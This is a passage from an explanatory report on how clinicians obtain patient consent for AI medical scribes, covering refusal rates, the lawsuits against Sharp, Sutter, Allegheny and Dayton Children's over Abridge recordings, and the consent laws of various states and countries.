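In the Toronto study, Huang and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in late 2024, and 15 described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a demand on the visit. One, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took 2 to 5 minutes. Visits there lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so the explanation took between about an eighth and half of the visit. This is one doctor's estimate, and a walk-in clinic presumably sees more new patients than most family practices do. Another doctor recalled patients who agreed to the recording before they had the information they wanted, then asked questions at length.

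An explanation that long can take more time than the scribe saves. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians using Nabla, the more successful scribe, cut their writing time by 41 seconds a note, while those without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds, so a two-minute explanation would take as long as the scribe saves on about five notes, and a five-minute explanation as long as it saves on about 13. The trial measured only the time physicians spent writing notes, so these savings don't account for the time they spent asking for consent.

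Swedish clinicians reported larger time savings. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 177 clinicians, who estimated that a typical note took 4.72 minutes with the scribe and 6.69 minutes without it. The time saved on one note would nearly cover a two-minute explanation. But the clinicians were estimating from memory, and all had used the scribe for at least three months. Those who had given up on it weren't eligible. The explanation would also take time mainly at the first visit, since a returning patient may need only a reminder.

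In the New Zealand survey, most respondents who asked for consent described the tool in only one or two sentences at the start of the visit. They usually mentioned what it does, data storage and privacy, but they gave patients conflicting information. Some said that no information was stored, others that the data was encrypted, and one that there was "probably similar risk to using Gmail". Nearly all the respondents with experience of scribes had used the same product, so product differences can't explain much of this variation. Only 41 of them, about two thirds of those who answered, had read its terms and conditions.

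A wrong answer about storage may do more damage than no answer, because a patient who is told that nothing is stored has no reason to ask where the recording goes. If he agrees because of that assurance and it is false, his consent is doubtful on Dougherty's account. This is so even though the doctor believed what she said, because she could have checked.

When patients with mental or sexual health concerns asked the Toronto walk-in doctor where the data was stored and who could see it, the doctor didn't feel able to answer fully. A few of the Toronto doctors had received training materials from their clinics, but most of the others had tried products on their own. British GPs often choose scribes in a similar way. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 151 of 240 current users had picked theirs partly on a colleague's recommendation, and only 63 said the practice had commissioned it.

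Patients hear a more consistent explanation when the organization decides what doctors should tell them. At the Swedish clinics, which all belong to one company, clinicians tell patients that an AI-based tool will transcribe the conversation as it happens, that it stores no audio, and that they can decline without affecting their care. Clinicians then ask for spoken consent, and written information is available on request. This takes perhaps 15 seconds. The explanation, as Sanmark and colleagues describe it, leaves out the vendor and the possibility of errors, but it does cover whether audio is stored, a question the New Zealand doctors answered in many different ways.

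### The patients they don't ask

Some doctors decide in advance to spare a patient the question. One of the Toronto doctors usually didn't mention the scribe at very sensitive appointments where it would be new to the patient, to avoid making a stressful visit worse. The doctors who did this followed no formal policy but relied on how well they knew the patient and how the patient seemed that day, much like the New York clinicians who went by "gut feeling".

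Sometimes a patient's question leads to a visit without the scribe. A New York physician recalled a man with a heavy accent who asked if the scribe would understand him. The physician didn't know, so they didn't use it. It isn't clear whether a clinic should count that as a refusal, and a doctor filling in a survey months later probably wouldn't report it as one.

Leaving the scribe off doesn't wrong patients the way recording them without permission might, because there is no recording to authorize. But they may lose something, because doctors who praised the scribe often mentioned the same kind of visit in which others left it off. One Toronto doctor said that mental health patients felt "more heard" when there was no typing. If doctors don't ask those patients, the patients can't decide whether the extra attention is worth being recorded.

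Selective asking also distorts refusal rates. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, ten of whom would refuse. She correctly guesses that six of them would and doesn't ask those six. Four of the 94 she asks refuse, so her refusal rate is about 4%, though 10% of her patients were unwilling.

The figures on use leave plenty of room for this. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that physicians in the Los Angeles trial used one product in 33.5% of visits and the other in 29.5%. British users in the second survey reported using theirs in an average of 60% of consultations, with individual answers from 5% to 100%. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that 100 physicians at Stanford's emergency department used a scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 visits, and that the patients they used it with were slightly younger (median age 38, against 41). Most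 of the other visits may have gone unrecorded for ordinary reasons, such as the doctor forgetting, the software failing, or the visit being too short to bother. Still, a refusal rate covers only the patients who were asked, and nobody has published how the rest differ.

### How many refuse

Most of the British GPs who routinely asked said that few patients refused. The best-known refusal rate comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Its *AI assists in medical visit note taking* reports that 7,260 Kaiser Permanente physicians used a scribe in about 2.5 million visits between October 2023 and December 2024. Lawrence and colleagues cite the system's own evaluation, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused where clinics followed standard procedures for telling them, such as signs or a spoken explanation. *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, an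 article from the American Medical Association, describes a one-page handout, posters and consent before each use. The two accounts don't make clear whether every patient was asked directly or some only passed a sign.

In the Los Angeles trial, physicians had to tell patients about the recording and get their spoken consent. The trial also tracked refusals, according to BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The Canadian palliative care pilot *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* was much smaller, with two trainee doctors asking 21 patients for consent.

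The most careful count of patient consent comes from a hospital study of a different technology. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, examined the records of 9,522 patients at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida. The hospital wanted to use cameras and sensors in patients' rooms to watch for falls and other dangers, and asked for consent on a form, usually at registration. Unlike most descriptions of scribes, the form mentioned outside partners, who might use de-identified data to develop technology.

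| Source | How patients learned of it | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, on Kaiser Permanente | Signs or a spoken explanation | Under 0.5% |
| UCLA Health | Physician asked aloud | Under 10% |
| *Ambient AI in primary care* | GP routinely sought consent; method not reported | 10% or fewer, according to 79 of 89 GPs |
| *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* | Doctor asked aloud | 0 of 21 |
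| Godsey and colleagues (room cameras, not scribes) | Form at registration | 1.9%, with consent missing or unobtainable for another 2.2% |

The entries for Los Angeles and Britain are upper limits, so the actual refusal rates could be as low as Kaiser's. The British GPs were also estimating, and a doctor who sees 30 patients a day is unlikely to remember how many said no last month. The palliative care result is weak evidence because even if one patient in ten were inclined to refuse, 21 patients in a row would all agree about 11% of the time.

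The "fewer than 10%" who refused in Los Angeles could be a share of the patients whom physicians asked or of all visits. The two scribe groups had 48,349 visits, and physicians used a scribe in about 15,250. If the figure is a share of patients asked, refusals explain at most about 5% of the visits without a scribe. If it is a share of all visits, as many as 4,800 patients could have refused, or about 24% of those asked. The first reading is more natural, but UCLA Health didn't specify the denominator in its announcement. The figure comes right after a summary of physicians' survey answers, so it might even be the physicians' impression. Sanmark and colleagues had data on more than 236,000 notes but collected nothing about individual patients, so their data provide no refusal rate for the Swedish deployment.

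### Why so few refuse

One in five of the Stanford patients who answered the question didn't want their clinician to use the scribe again, and that figure excludes anyone who had refused it. Kaiser's refusal rate is at least 40 times lower. The gap needs explaining, even though Kaiser's figure measures refusals made in front of a clinician and Stanford's measures preferences given in an email survey.

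Differences between the patients probably explain little of the gap. Three in five of the Stanford respondents were 70 or older, and at the Mayo hospital older patients refused less often than younger ones (1.3% of those 75 and over, against 3.2% of those under 45). If refusal of scribes follows the same pattern, Stanford's age mix should have made unwillingness look rarer. Unwilling patients may have been more likely to answer the survey, but they would have had to be about 50 times as likely to answer as willing ones to raise a true rate of 0.5% to one in five.

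Contentment explains much more of the agreement. Four in five of the Stanford patients who answered were happy to have the scribe again, and there is no reason to suspect hidden pressure behind their agreement. Some of the others had probably agreed willingly and then found that the scribe did little for them. Of the 388 patients who didn't want it again and also rated its usefulness, 238 had found it unhelpful or only slightly helpful. A patient may also mildly prefer to do without a scribe but knowingly agree to it as a favor to a doctor she likes. These explanations fit less well for the 150 or so who found the scribe helpful and still didn't want it again, because something other than its usefulness must have bothered them.

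Some patients may not refuse because they don't notice there is anything to refuse. This is most likely where clinics rely on signs, so it could explain part of Kaiser's very low refusal rate. People can also sign a form without taking it in. In New York, only 55% agreed after the fuller description of the scribe, but at the Mayo hospital 96% consented to cameras on a form that mentioned outside partners. Some of the difference may be because cameras that might detect a fall benefit patients more directly than a scribe does. But Godsey and colleagues also suggest that patients may have treated the form as routine, been too ill to pay much attention, or feared that refusing would affect their care even though the form said it wouldn't. They conclude that a record of consent doesn't establish that the patient understood or chose freely.

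Patients may also agree out of deference. A New York physician reported that patients say "Anything to help you, Doc," which could express affection, submission or both. Ballantyne and colleagues warn that the power imbalance between doctors and patients may unduly pressure patients to agree. The Mayo result is some evidence against the idea that deference to one's own doctor explains most of the low refusal rates, because very few patients there refused even though the request usually came at registration. But patients may also defer to hospitals. Black patients at the Mayo hospital refused about twice as often as white patients (3.7% against 1.7%). Godsey and colleagues think differences in trust might be one reason, though they had no data on trust, income or patients' earlier experiences of care.

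A clinic could separate these explanations by randomly varying how it asks. If patients are content, who asks and how should make little difference. If they defer to the doctor, more should refuse when a receptionist asks, or when they can answer at home. If they don't notice the request, more should refuse when someone asks aloud instead of pointing to a sign. With about 600 patients in each group, a clinic could reliably detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 5%, and a busy practice sees that many patients in a few weeks. Until someone runs this test, low refusal rates are good evidence that asking rarely stops a clinic from using its scribe, but only weak evidence of what patients think they have agreed to.

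### Patients who change their minds during the visit

Patients who agree to a scribe sometimes change their minds during the visit. One Toronto doctor described a patient who agreed and later asked for the scribe to be turned off. The doctor said this usually happened when patients arrived vulnerable and stressed and didn't want to think about one more new thing. Another doctor had a patient with a very sensitive problem who didn't want it recorded, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor suspected that the patient didn't want anyone else to judge his problem and write it up, and said he "just wanted me to do it."

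If the doctor read him correctly, better security or faster deletion would not have changed his mind. Huang and colleagues found that other doctors had the same impression of such patients. The researchers didn't interview any patients, though, so these are doctors' guesses about why people objected. Patients who distrust the company may say they just don't want to be recorded, to avoid arguing about it.

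No study reports how often patients withdraw consent during a visit. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients who seemed to hold back or change their minds, but that figure counts doctors, not patients, and some of the patients they described never asked for anything to be switched off. Refusal rates may also leave out withdrawals, because a clinic that records consent at the start of a visit has no particular reason to change the record when the patient later asks for the microphone to be turned off. The Mayo study avoided this by counting patients who revoked their consent as refusals.

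The Mayo hospital also made withdrawal easier. A patient could tell any member of the care team or fill in a form, and once staff had updated the record, the system automatically turned off the monitoring. A light or other indicator in the room showed when the monitoring was active. With a scribe on the doctor's phone or laptop, the patient usually has to interrupt the doctor, who must then stop the recording by hand.

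When a doctor stops the recording partway through a visit, she still has to decide what to do with the part already made. Suppose the man with the sore knee agrees to the scribe but, ten minutes in, starts to talk about his drinking and asks the doctor to turn it off. He may want only the rest of the visit kept private, or he may want everything deleted. The doctor should ask him which, and she can honor his answer only if she knows whether pressing stop deletes the audio, keeps it or sends it off to become a draft note. She may not know this if she chose the scribe on a colleague's recommendation and never read the terms. Ballantyne and colleagues list pausing a recording among the unresolved legal issues, along with the duty to keep health data and patients' right to see it.

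## What lawsuits and court rulings show

Whether a doctor breaks the law by recording a visit without asking depends largely on where she practices. Legislators wrote American recording laws long before AI scribes existed, with wiretaps and hidden microphones in mind. Since November 2025, patients have sued at least five health systems over AI scribes, all supplied by the vendor Abridge. No court appears to have decided whether any of those patients consented. A judge in Washington State has ruled on a different question, whether a patient can have a copy of the audio.

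### What recording law requires

In most states, one person in a conversation may record it without telling the others. *HIPAA Versus CIPA (California Invasion of Privacy Act)*, a 2020 paper, counted 39 of these one-party states and 11 all-party states, where everyone has to agree. *All about AI scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, puts the number of all-party states at more than a dozen. Counts differ partly because some states have different rules for phone calls and in-person conversations.

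New York is a one-party consent state. CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) found no New York law or regulation that deals with AI scribes. Eavesdropping is a felony there, but only if nobody in the conversation has agreed to the recording. A doctor who turns on the scribe has agreed to it, so the eavesdropping law doesn't require her to get the patient's consent.

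Maryland requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to recording, and Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics points out that this includes relatives and caregivers in the examination room. California has a similar rule, and CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) tells doctors to get explicit agreement, which can be spoken, before recording starts.

The federal privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't require the patient's consent in the other states. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* explains that HIPAA permits many uses of patient data for treatment, payment and running the clinic, and that it is not a general consent rule for scribes. The clinic may need written assurances from the vendor, but the patient is not a party to that agreement.

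In some places, recording a medical visit has been illegal even when the provider and patient both agree. At a Vermont hearing in January 2026, a legislative lawyer explained that existing law barred both providers and patients from recording telehealth visits (transcribed by Golden Dome VT, 2026). The bill under discussion would allow recording if both agreed.

Recording law therefore covers only the first thing a patient's yes might authorize, the recording itself. If a patient in California says "sure" when the doctor asks to record the visit, the doctor has probably satisfied the recording statute, even if nobody mentioned the software's mistakes or checked what the patient understood. In New York, a doctor can comply without asking the patient. Lawrence and colleagues cite a legal commentary in which Cohen and others argue that patients need more than a generic disclosure and that clinicians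 must obtain informed, meaningful consent.

### Sharp HealthCare and the sentence in the chart

Jose Saucedo says he learned only from reading his medical notes that a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment. He filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of many people with the same claim, against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego County Superior Court. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, which draws on the complaint, dates the filing to late November 2025.

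Saucedo alleges that Sharp began using Abridge that April without telling patients or giving them a chance to refuse (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He also alleges that the app sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it. He says that when he contacted the clinic, it apologized, confirmed the recording and told him the file might stay on the servers for about a month.

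He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He wants damages, corrected medical records and a court order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. ArcaMax reports that the suit cites a state law allowing $5,000 per violation. If a court accepted the whole class and counted one violation per patient, damages would come to $500 million. Sharp told reporters that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so his claims remain allegations.

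Saucedo's lawyers also rely on California's medical confidentiality act, which they say requires written authorization before a provider shares identifiable information with an outside company. If they are right, a patient who fully understands the scribe and agrees to it aloud may still not have legally consented to the vendor's role. But the act has an exception for companies that process medical data or do administrative work for a provider, and Sharp could argue that Abridge is one of them.

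Saucedo's most troubling allegation is that Abridge automatically inserted statements into the notes saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when no such conversation had taken place. Nobody has proved this in court or shown whether the words came from the AI, a fixed template or a doctor.

A template could easily produce a false statement of this kind. CTRC offers doctors a sample chart entry with the statement that the patient "provided verbal consent to audio recording for documentation purposes". This is useful if the doctor adds it after asking, but if a clinic builds it into its standard note, it will appear whether or not she asked. Clinics have some reason to automate it, because lawyers advise them to keep such records. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* recommends a standard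 process for obtaining and documenting consent at every visit.

A consent statement that appears automatically is not evidence that anyone consented, and it would undermine any study that counted consents from charts. If Saucedo's account is accurate, his doctor also signed a note containing a false statement about something she had failed to do at that visit. That error should be far easier to catch than a missing allergy, so the case would suggest that some doctors do not review their drafts carefully.

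A clinic can check its own records fairly cheaply. The doctor could enter the consent statement by hand, and the clinic could phone a random sample of patients within a day or two to ask whether anyone had requested their permission. If 5% of the statements were false, a sample of 60 patients would have about a 95% chance of including at least one whose record contained a false statement. Some patients will have forgotten being asked, so a single "no" would justify a closer look at that doctor's notes but wouldn't prove that the doctor hadn't asked.

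### The wiretap suits that followed

On April 8, 2026, patients filed a similar proposed class action against two other California organizations, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court in San Francisco. According to Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026), they say they received care within the previous six months without clear notice that an AI platform would record their conversations. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) lists claims under California's privacy and medical confidentiality acts and the federal Wiretap Act. No decision on these claims appears to have been reported either.

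The phrase "clear notice" leaves room for a dispute over whether patients consented, which Saucedo's allegations mostly avoid. Sutter or MemorialCare might point to a poster or a line in a registration form. A court would then have to decide whether patients who passed the poster or signed the form had agreed to be recorded. People rarely read such material, as the website experiments found, but courts often hold people to documents they signed without reading.

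The next suit came from Pennsylvania, another all-party consent state. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported in November on a class action over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network, a Pittsburgh-area hospital group. The patients allege that recording them with AI violated the state's wiretapping law. As of early December, about a month into the case, no answer from the health network or court ruling appears to have been reported.

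Allegheny's parent company, Highmark Health, also owns an insurer. In August 2025 Abridge (2025) announced that Allegheny would use its scribe throughout the network and that Highmark was working with it on prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before it will pay for some treatments. They planned to handle this while the doctor and patient talked. The announcement doesn't show that the insurer receives recordings or that the lawsuit concerns this function. But a patient who agreed to the software's use for the doctor's notes has not agreed to its use for prior authorization.

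Pennsylvania judges have reached different results on wiretap claims about another technology, the trackers that hospital websites use to send data to companies such as Google and Meta. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit against Penn Highlands Healthcare because the patients had not been specific enough about how it had harmed them (Hanson, 2026, *Pa. Health Network Escapes Wiretapping Suit, For Now*). That July another hospital failed to get most of a similar case dismissed (Law360, *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*). The Allegheny suit could likewise fail for a reason unrelated to whether patients agreed.

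### Dayton Children's and the vendor's own use

In late November 2026, a mother named in court papers as Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in Ohio. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports her allegation that the hospital used Abridge, an AI recording tool, during her children's visits "without meaningful informed consent". She also alleges that nobody told the family before or during the visit that the tool was recording. The children's care included mental health services and an emergency room visit.

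She also alleges that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). She says the hospital failed to get parents' proper consent for this use and in some cases left out details about training AI. The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly dispute[s]" the allegations and uses secure tools that comply with HIPAA. Van Alstin writes that the case already has class-action status, but this is probably a mistake, because courts normally decide that long after a suit begins.

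Ohio generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one party consents, so the clinicians' agreement may have been enough to make the recording lawful. The federal Wiretap Act has a similar rule, but it makes an exception for recordings made to commit a crime or another legal wrong, so the vendor's alleged use of the audio is especially important to Doe's case. That use also matters ethically, because a parent's agreement to note-taking would not cover training the vendor's models.

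Abridge says in its privacy policy that it removes identifying details from conversations and uses them to develop new products, including machine learning tools, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. But Kaiser Permanente, another customer, says Abridge does not train its models on Kaiser patients' data. The terms seem to vary between customers, so the general policy doesn't show what happened to recordings from Dayton. The hospital's contract with the vendor would be much better evidence.

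The scale of the recording is also uncertain. Doe alleges that Dayton Children's had adopted the scribe in all its clinics by May 2025, while Van Alstin cites a local news report from about that time that put use at about a quarter of providers. Both could be true if every clinic had access but most clinicians had not started using it.

### Five health systems out of hundreds

According to Proof News, Abridge says that more than 270 of the largest American health systems use its scribe and that it expects to capture over 100 million conversations in 2026. The five systems facing these suits are less than 2% of those health systems. The lack of suits against the rest doesn't show that they ask patients properly, because patients who don't know about a recording are the least likely to sue over it. Saucedo says he found out only because he read his notes.

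The suits also don't establish what typically happens at medical visits. A class action needs only one willing patient and a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing, and fixed damages of $5,000 make California an attractive place to sue. All five health systems used Abridge, perhaps because many hospitals have adopted it. Even if clinicians asked before 99.9% of those 100 million conversations, they would still record about 100,000 a year without asking, enough to lead to a few lawsuits.

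Surveys, despite their flaws, are better than lawsuits for estimating how often doctors ask for consent. But a lawsuit could reveal much more about one organization if it reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Lawyers could then obtain the vendor contract, the note template and perhaps a log of when each recording began. Those documents could show whether the consent statements at Sharp appeared automatically. A settlement before discovery might compensate patients without revealing anything new to the public.

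### A recording the patient can't have

Gail Renee Raphael, a patient in Washington State, wanted the audio that DAX, Microsoft's AI scribe, had recorded during a telehealth visit with her primary care doctor in March 2026. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* called the dispute a possible sign of litigation to come. In August a Clark County Superior Court judge ruled that she had no right to the recording, according to the AMA. The judge held that it served an "administrative purpose" and was therefore exempt from disclosure.

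The AMA, which filed a brief in the case with Washington's medical and hospital associations, compares the audio to handwritten notes. The comparison is partly right, because doctors who jot down notes during a visit and write them up later have never had to keep the originals for the patient. But those notes contain only what the doctor chose to write, while the audio contains what the patient said. Unlike the notes, the recording would probably settle a disagreement between them about whether the patient mentioned an aspirin allergy.

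Calling the recordings "administrative" may also become harder to defend as clinics and vendors find more uses for the audio. Washington's health records law lets providers withhold information they compiled and use *solely* for administrative purposes or certain others, such as litigation or quality assurance. A recording that a vendor also uses to build products, or that a doctor replays to decide on treatment, fits that description less well than one the clinic uses to draft a note and then deletes.

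A ruling by a county trial court doesn't bind other judges, even in Washington. Federal law might also lead to a different answer. HIPAA gives patients the right to see their "designated record set" and request corrections to it. That set includes the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. Thompson Coburn says it is unsettled whether a scribe's audio and drafts belong to the set. McDermott warns that if a doctor puts off finishing the note, the recording or transcript may become part of the set by default.

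For now, an American patient who suspects an error can read the signed note and ask for a correction, which the clinic may refuse if it believes the note is accurate. She can't count on getting the recording, which would be the best evidence of the error. Patients in England have a right to obtain recordings, but that right is of little use once the audio has been deleted, which often happens quickly. UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* tells patients that all Abridge recordings are deleted after 30 days, so a patient whose specialist spots a mistake six months later can't get the recording.

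While the audio still exists, the patient could ask the clinic to keep it and have someone compare it with the note. She could also record the visit herself. She generally doesn't need the doctor's permission in a one-party-consent state, but she does in Washington or California. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Dear doctor* advises patients who use recording apps to compare the app's summary with the provider's note and call the office about any discrepancy. Using an app gives another company a copy of the visit, unless the app is just the phone's voice recorder.

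Washington requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to its recording, so Raphael's doctor needed her agreement to make a recording that she then had no right to hear. This matters for consent as well as for correcting notes, because some patients may agree partly on the assumption that a recording will protect them in a dispute. A clinic that intends to refuse requests for the audio should say so when it asks for consent, since many patients would reasonably expect to be able to get a recording of their own voice.

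### Kaiser's therapists

Most of the lawsuits allege that nobody properly asked patients for consent. Mental health staff at Kaiser Permanente complain instead that clinicians must ask for consent but can't answer the obvious questions. *Your Medical Provider Might Be Recording Your Mental Health Care Visits* (American Community Media, 2026) reports that several staff members said the consent process doesn't explain how long or where Kaiser keeps recordings or who can access them. They said this was partly because Kaiser hadn't told them, even when they asked.

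Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland who doesn't use the scribe, described management's reply as "We are compliant. That's it." If these accounts are accurate, clinicians asked and their employer declined to tell them. On Millum and Bromwich's view, the employer could then be said to control the patient's decision by withholding facts, even though the therapist is being honest.

Staff also described pressure to use the scribe. Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues in workplace investigations over late notes, said managers often recommend Abridge as a way to avoid further discipline. She also said Kaiser trains clinicians to tell patients that the tool reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families. A patient who hears this may feel that refusing would be unkind, even if he does not want his therapy recorded.

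Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, said that when she was a patient, her doctor told her he would be using the app and didn't ask permission. She refused after a moment and he stopped the recording, but he seemed uncomfortable afterward, and she later changed doctors. If her account is right, the recording started without her consent. Kaiser says that clinicians must get consent before using Abridge and that "No one is recorded without their knowledge and consent."

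These accounts come from a handful of people, some of them in a labor dispute with Kaiser. Mental health workers and nurses in Northern California held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026, and the mental health workers' union wants a promise that new technology will assist employees and not replace them. Proof News found that some therapists also fear Kaiser will use any time saved to give them more patients. These concerns give the workers reasons to dislike the scribe that are unrelated to patients' consent. A Kaiser spokesperson said the scribe was optional for staff and patients.

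Not all Kaiser staff dislike the AI scribe. Lisa Whelan, a social worker at a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, told Proof News that its draft notes were "pretty darn good" and that she liked being able to look back at transcripts. But she objected to how long Kaiser kept the audio, which she wanted destroyed once she had finished her note.

Patients have more reason to care about that in therapy than in a knee examination. A therapist might write a few sentences after a session of nearly an hour, while a transcript preserves everything the patient said. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, warned in the American Community Media article that mental health information can affect custody disputes, immigration cases and security clearances. Proof News investigated a different company, a telehealth platform, and found that transcripts of one patient's therapy had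 been revealed in court.

Kaiser's own replies suggest that it could easily narrow the information gap. Its spokesperson told Proof News only that it keeps documentation "for a limited period", but Kaiser told American Community Media that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and that nobody uses the data to train AI models. A therapist could tell a patient both facts in about ten seconds. The patient would still need to know who can listen to the recording during those 14 days and whether Kaiser deletes the transcript at the same time.

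## Policies that require a yes and policies that let patients opt out

California's policy on AI scribes is opt-in and England's is opt-out. If a patient doesn't answer when the doctor mentions the scribe, a doctor in California should leave it off, while one in England may turn it on. Under guidance in both places, doctors should speak to the patient before recording starts, so the two policies are closer than their labels suggest. Some American states have recently passed laws that are neither opt-in nor opt-out. They require doctors to tell patients about the scribe but don't give patients a right to refuse it.

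### Where the patient has to agree

In its guide for California doctors, CTRC recommends asking for consent at every visit and getting an explicit answer from everyone in the room or on the call. A sign is not enough, and a signed form is optional. CTRC warns that the form shouldn't replace asking about the particular visit. If someone withdraws consent, the doctor should stop recording immediately. The guide isn't law, but a clinic that followed it would have a much better defense against a lawsuit like Saucedo's than a clinic that relied on a sign.

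Canadian advice also favors asking patients for consent. The Canadian Medical Protective Association's *AI Scribes* (2023, revised December 2025) tells doctors to get consent before recording and to explain the risks to privacy and accuracy. Ontario's privacy commissioner treats express consent as a best practice, according to Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes*.

The provinces differ on how often to ask. OntarioMD, which helps Ontario doctors adopt technology, advises getting express consent before the first use (Digital Health Canada, 2025). Health PEI's *AI Scribe Consent Scripts*, written for Prince Edward Island, have doctors ask patients whether they understand that their consent will continue until they withdraw it. Asking once saves time and keeps the question from becoming routine. But doctors would not have to ask again if a man who agreed at a visit about his knee came back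 two years later to talk about his drinking.

Nova Scotia has both kinds of rule. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Scribes in Clinical Care*, from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Nova Scotia, requires express consent for a "recording" scribe but only "knowledgeable implied consent" for a "streaming" one, which presumably processes speech as it arrives without keeping the audio. For a streaming scribe, the health authority must inform patients before the appointment, for example through a waiting-room poster or a news release.

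Whether the audio is kept matters for privacy. But a scribe that transcribes speech without saving the audio can put a wrong allergy in the record as easily as one that saves it, and an outside company may still receive the speech. Few people read a health authority's news releases before seeing the doctor. A patient who missed the release and walked past the poster does not give knowledgeable consent by staying silent.

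Australian guidance is more uniform. Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, requires informed consent before a practitioner records a private conversation or enters patient data into an AI tool, according to MinterEllison's *Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners*. In *Using AI scribing software* (2025), ACRRM, the college for rural doctors, calls for explicit consent before each consultation. Recording a private conversation without consent is a crime in some states and territories, according to InSight+ (2026).

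Much of the practical advice in Australia comes from doctors' insurers. MDA National (2026) warns that a sign in the waiting room or a note on a booking site "will not protect you". Because this advice is about protecting the doctor, it concerns what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent. MDA National still expects quite a lot from doctors, including telling patients what happens to the transcript, which some products never store and others keep indefinitely.

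Avant, another insurer, thinks "I'm using software to assist with your medical record" may fall short of informed consent, because it doesn't describe how the scribe collects and uses the patient's data. MIPS tells doctors that patients must both understand and consent to certain points. A doctor can't tell from a yes whether the patient understands them, and the experiments on consent forms suggest that many patients wouldn't.

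### American laws that stop at notice

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) began as an opt-in bill. It required health professionals to get spoken consent before recording a visit for AI transcription, and to continue the visit without the software if the patient refused. A House committee removed both the consent requirement and the right to refuse. The final version, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026), took effect on August 1 and only requires the professional to disclose the recording aloud before it begins. The bill's web page, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026), still carries the original description, under which providers must obtain consent. A patient who looked up the law there could wrongly believe that her consent was required.

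Each Louisiana clinic decides how to respond when a patient objects to AI-assisted recording. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* advises organizations to decide in advance whether they will let patients opt out. A professional who doesn't tell the patient about the recording beforehand risks discipline from the licensing board, but Louisiana's act rules out civil liability unless the failure was grossly negligent or willful.

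The operative section of Rhode Island's law, also passed in 2026, is 43 words long, according to Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026). It requires providers to notify patients that AI is documenting the visit and to review the documentation for accuracy afterward. It doesn't give patients a way to opt out, although Senator Pamela Lauria said the bill ensures that they "have the option to opt-out" in the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release, *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026). The section also doesn't specify when or how to notify patients, so a line in the registration papers might be enough.

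The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026) did not include the duty to review when it was introduced. Legislators added that duty later, and it may be more useful than the notice requirement, because a patient benefits from a checked note whether or not she understood the notice.

Notice is useful because nearly half of Americans in the Pew survey weren't sure whether AI had played a part in their care. But a patient's silence after a notice like Louisiana's can't amount to implied consent, because silence implies agreement only if objecting would have made a difference.

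States have been much stricter about therapy. Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars a therapist who records or transcribes a session from using AI to prepare the notes without the client's written consent, which the client can revoke. The therapist must first explain in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count as consent, so a sentence about scribes in a general registration form wouldn't be enough.

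The Illinois law, however, exempts physicians, including psychiatrists, and doesn't require therapists to name the vendor or explain how long it keeps the audio. Rhode Island passed a similar law in 2026 that covers psychiatrists, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes consent rules for mental health professionals in Maine and, from January 2027, in Arizona.

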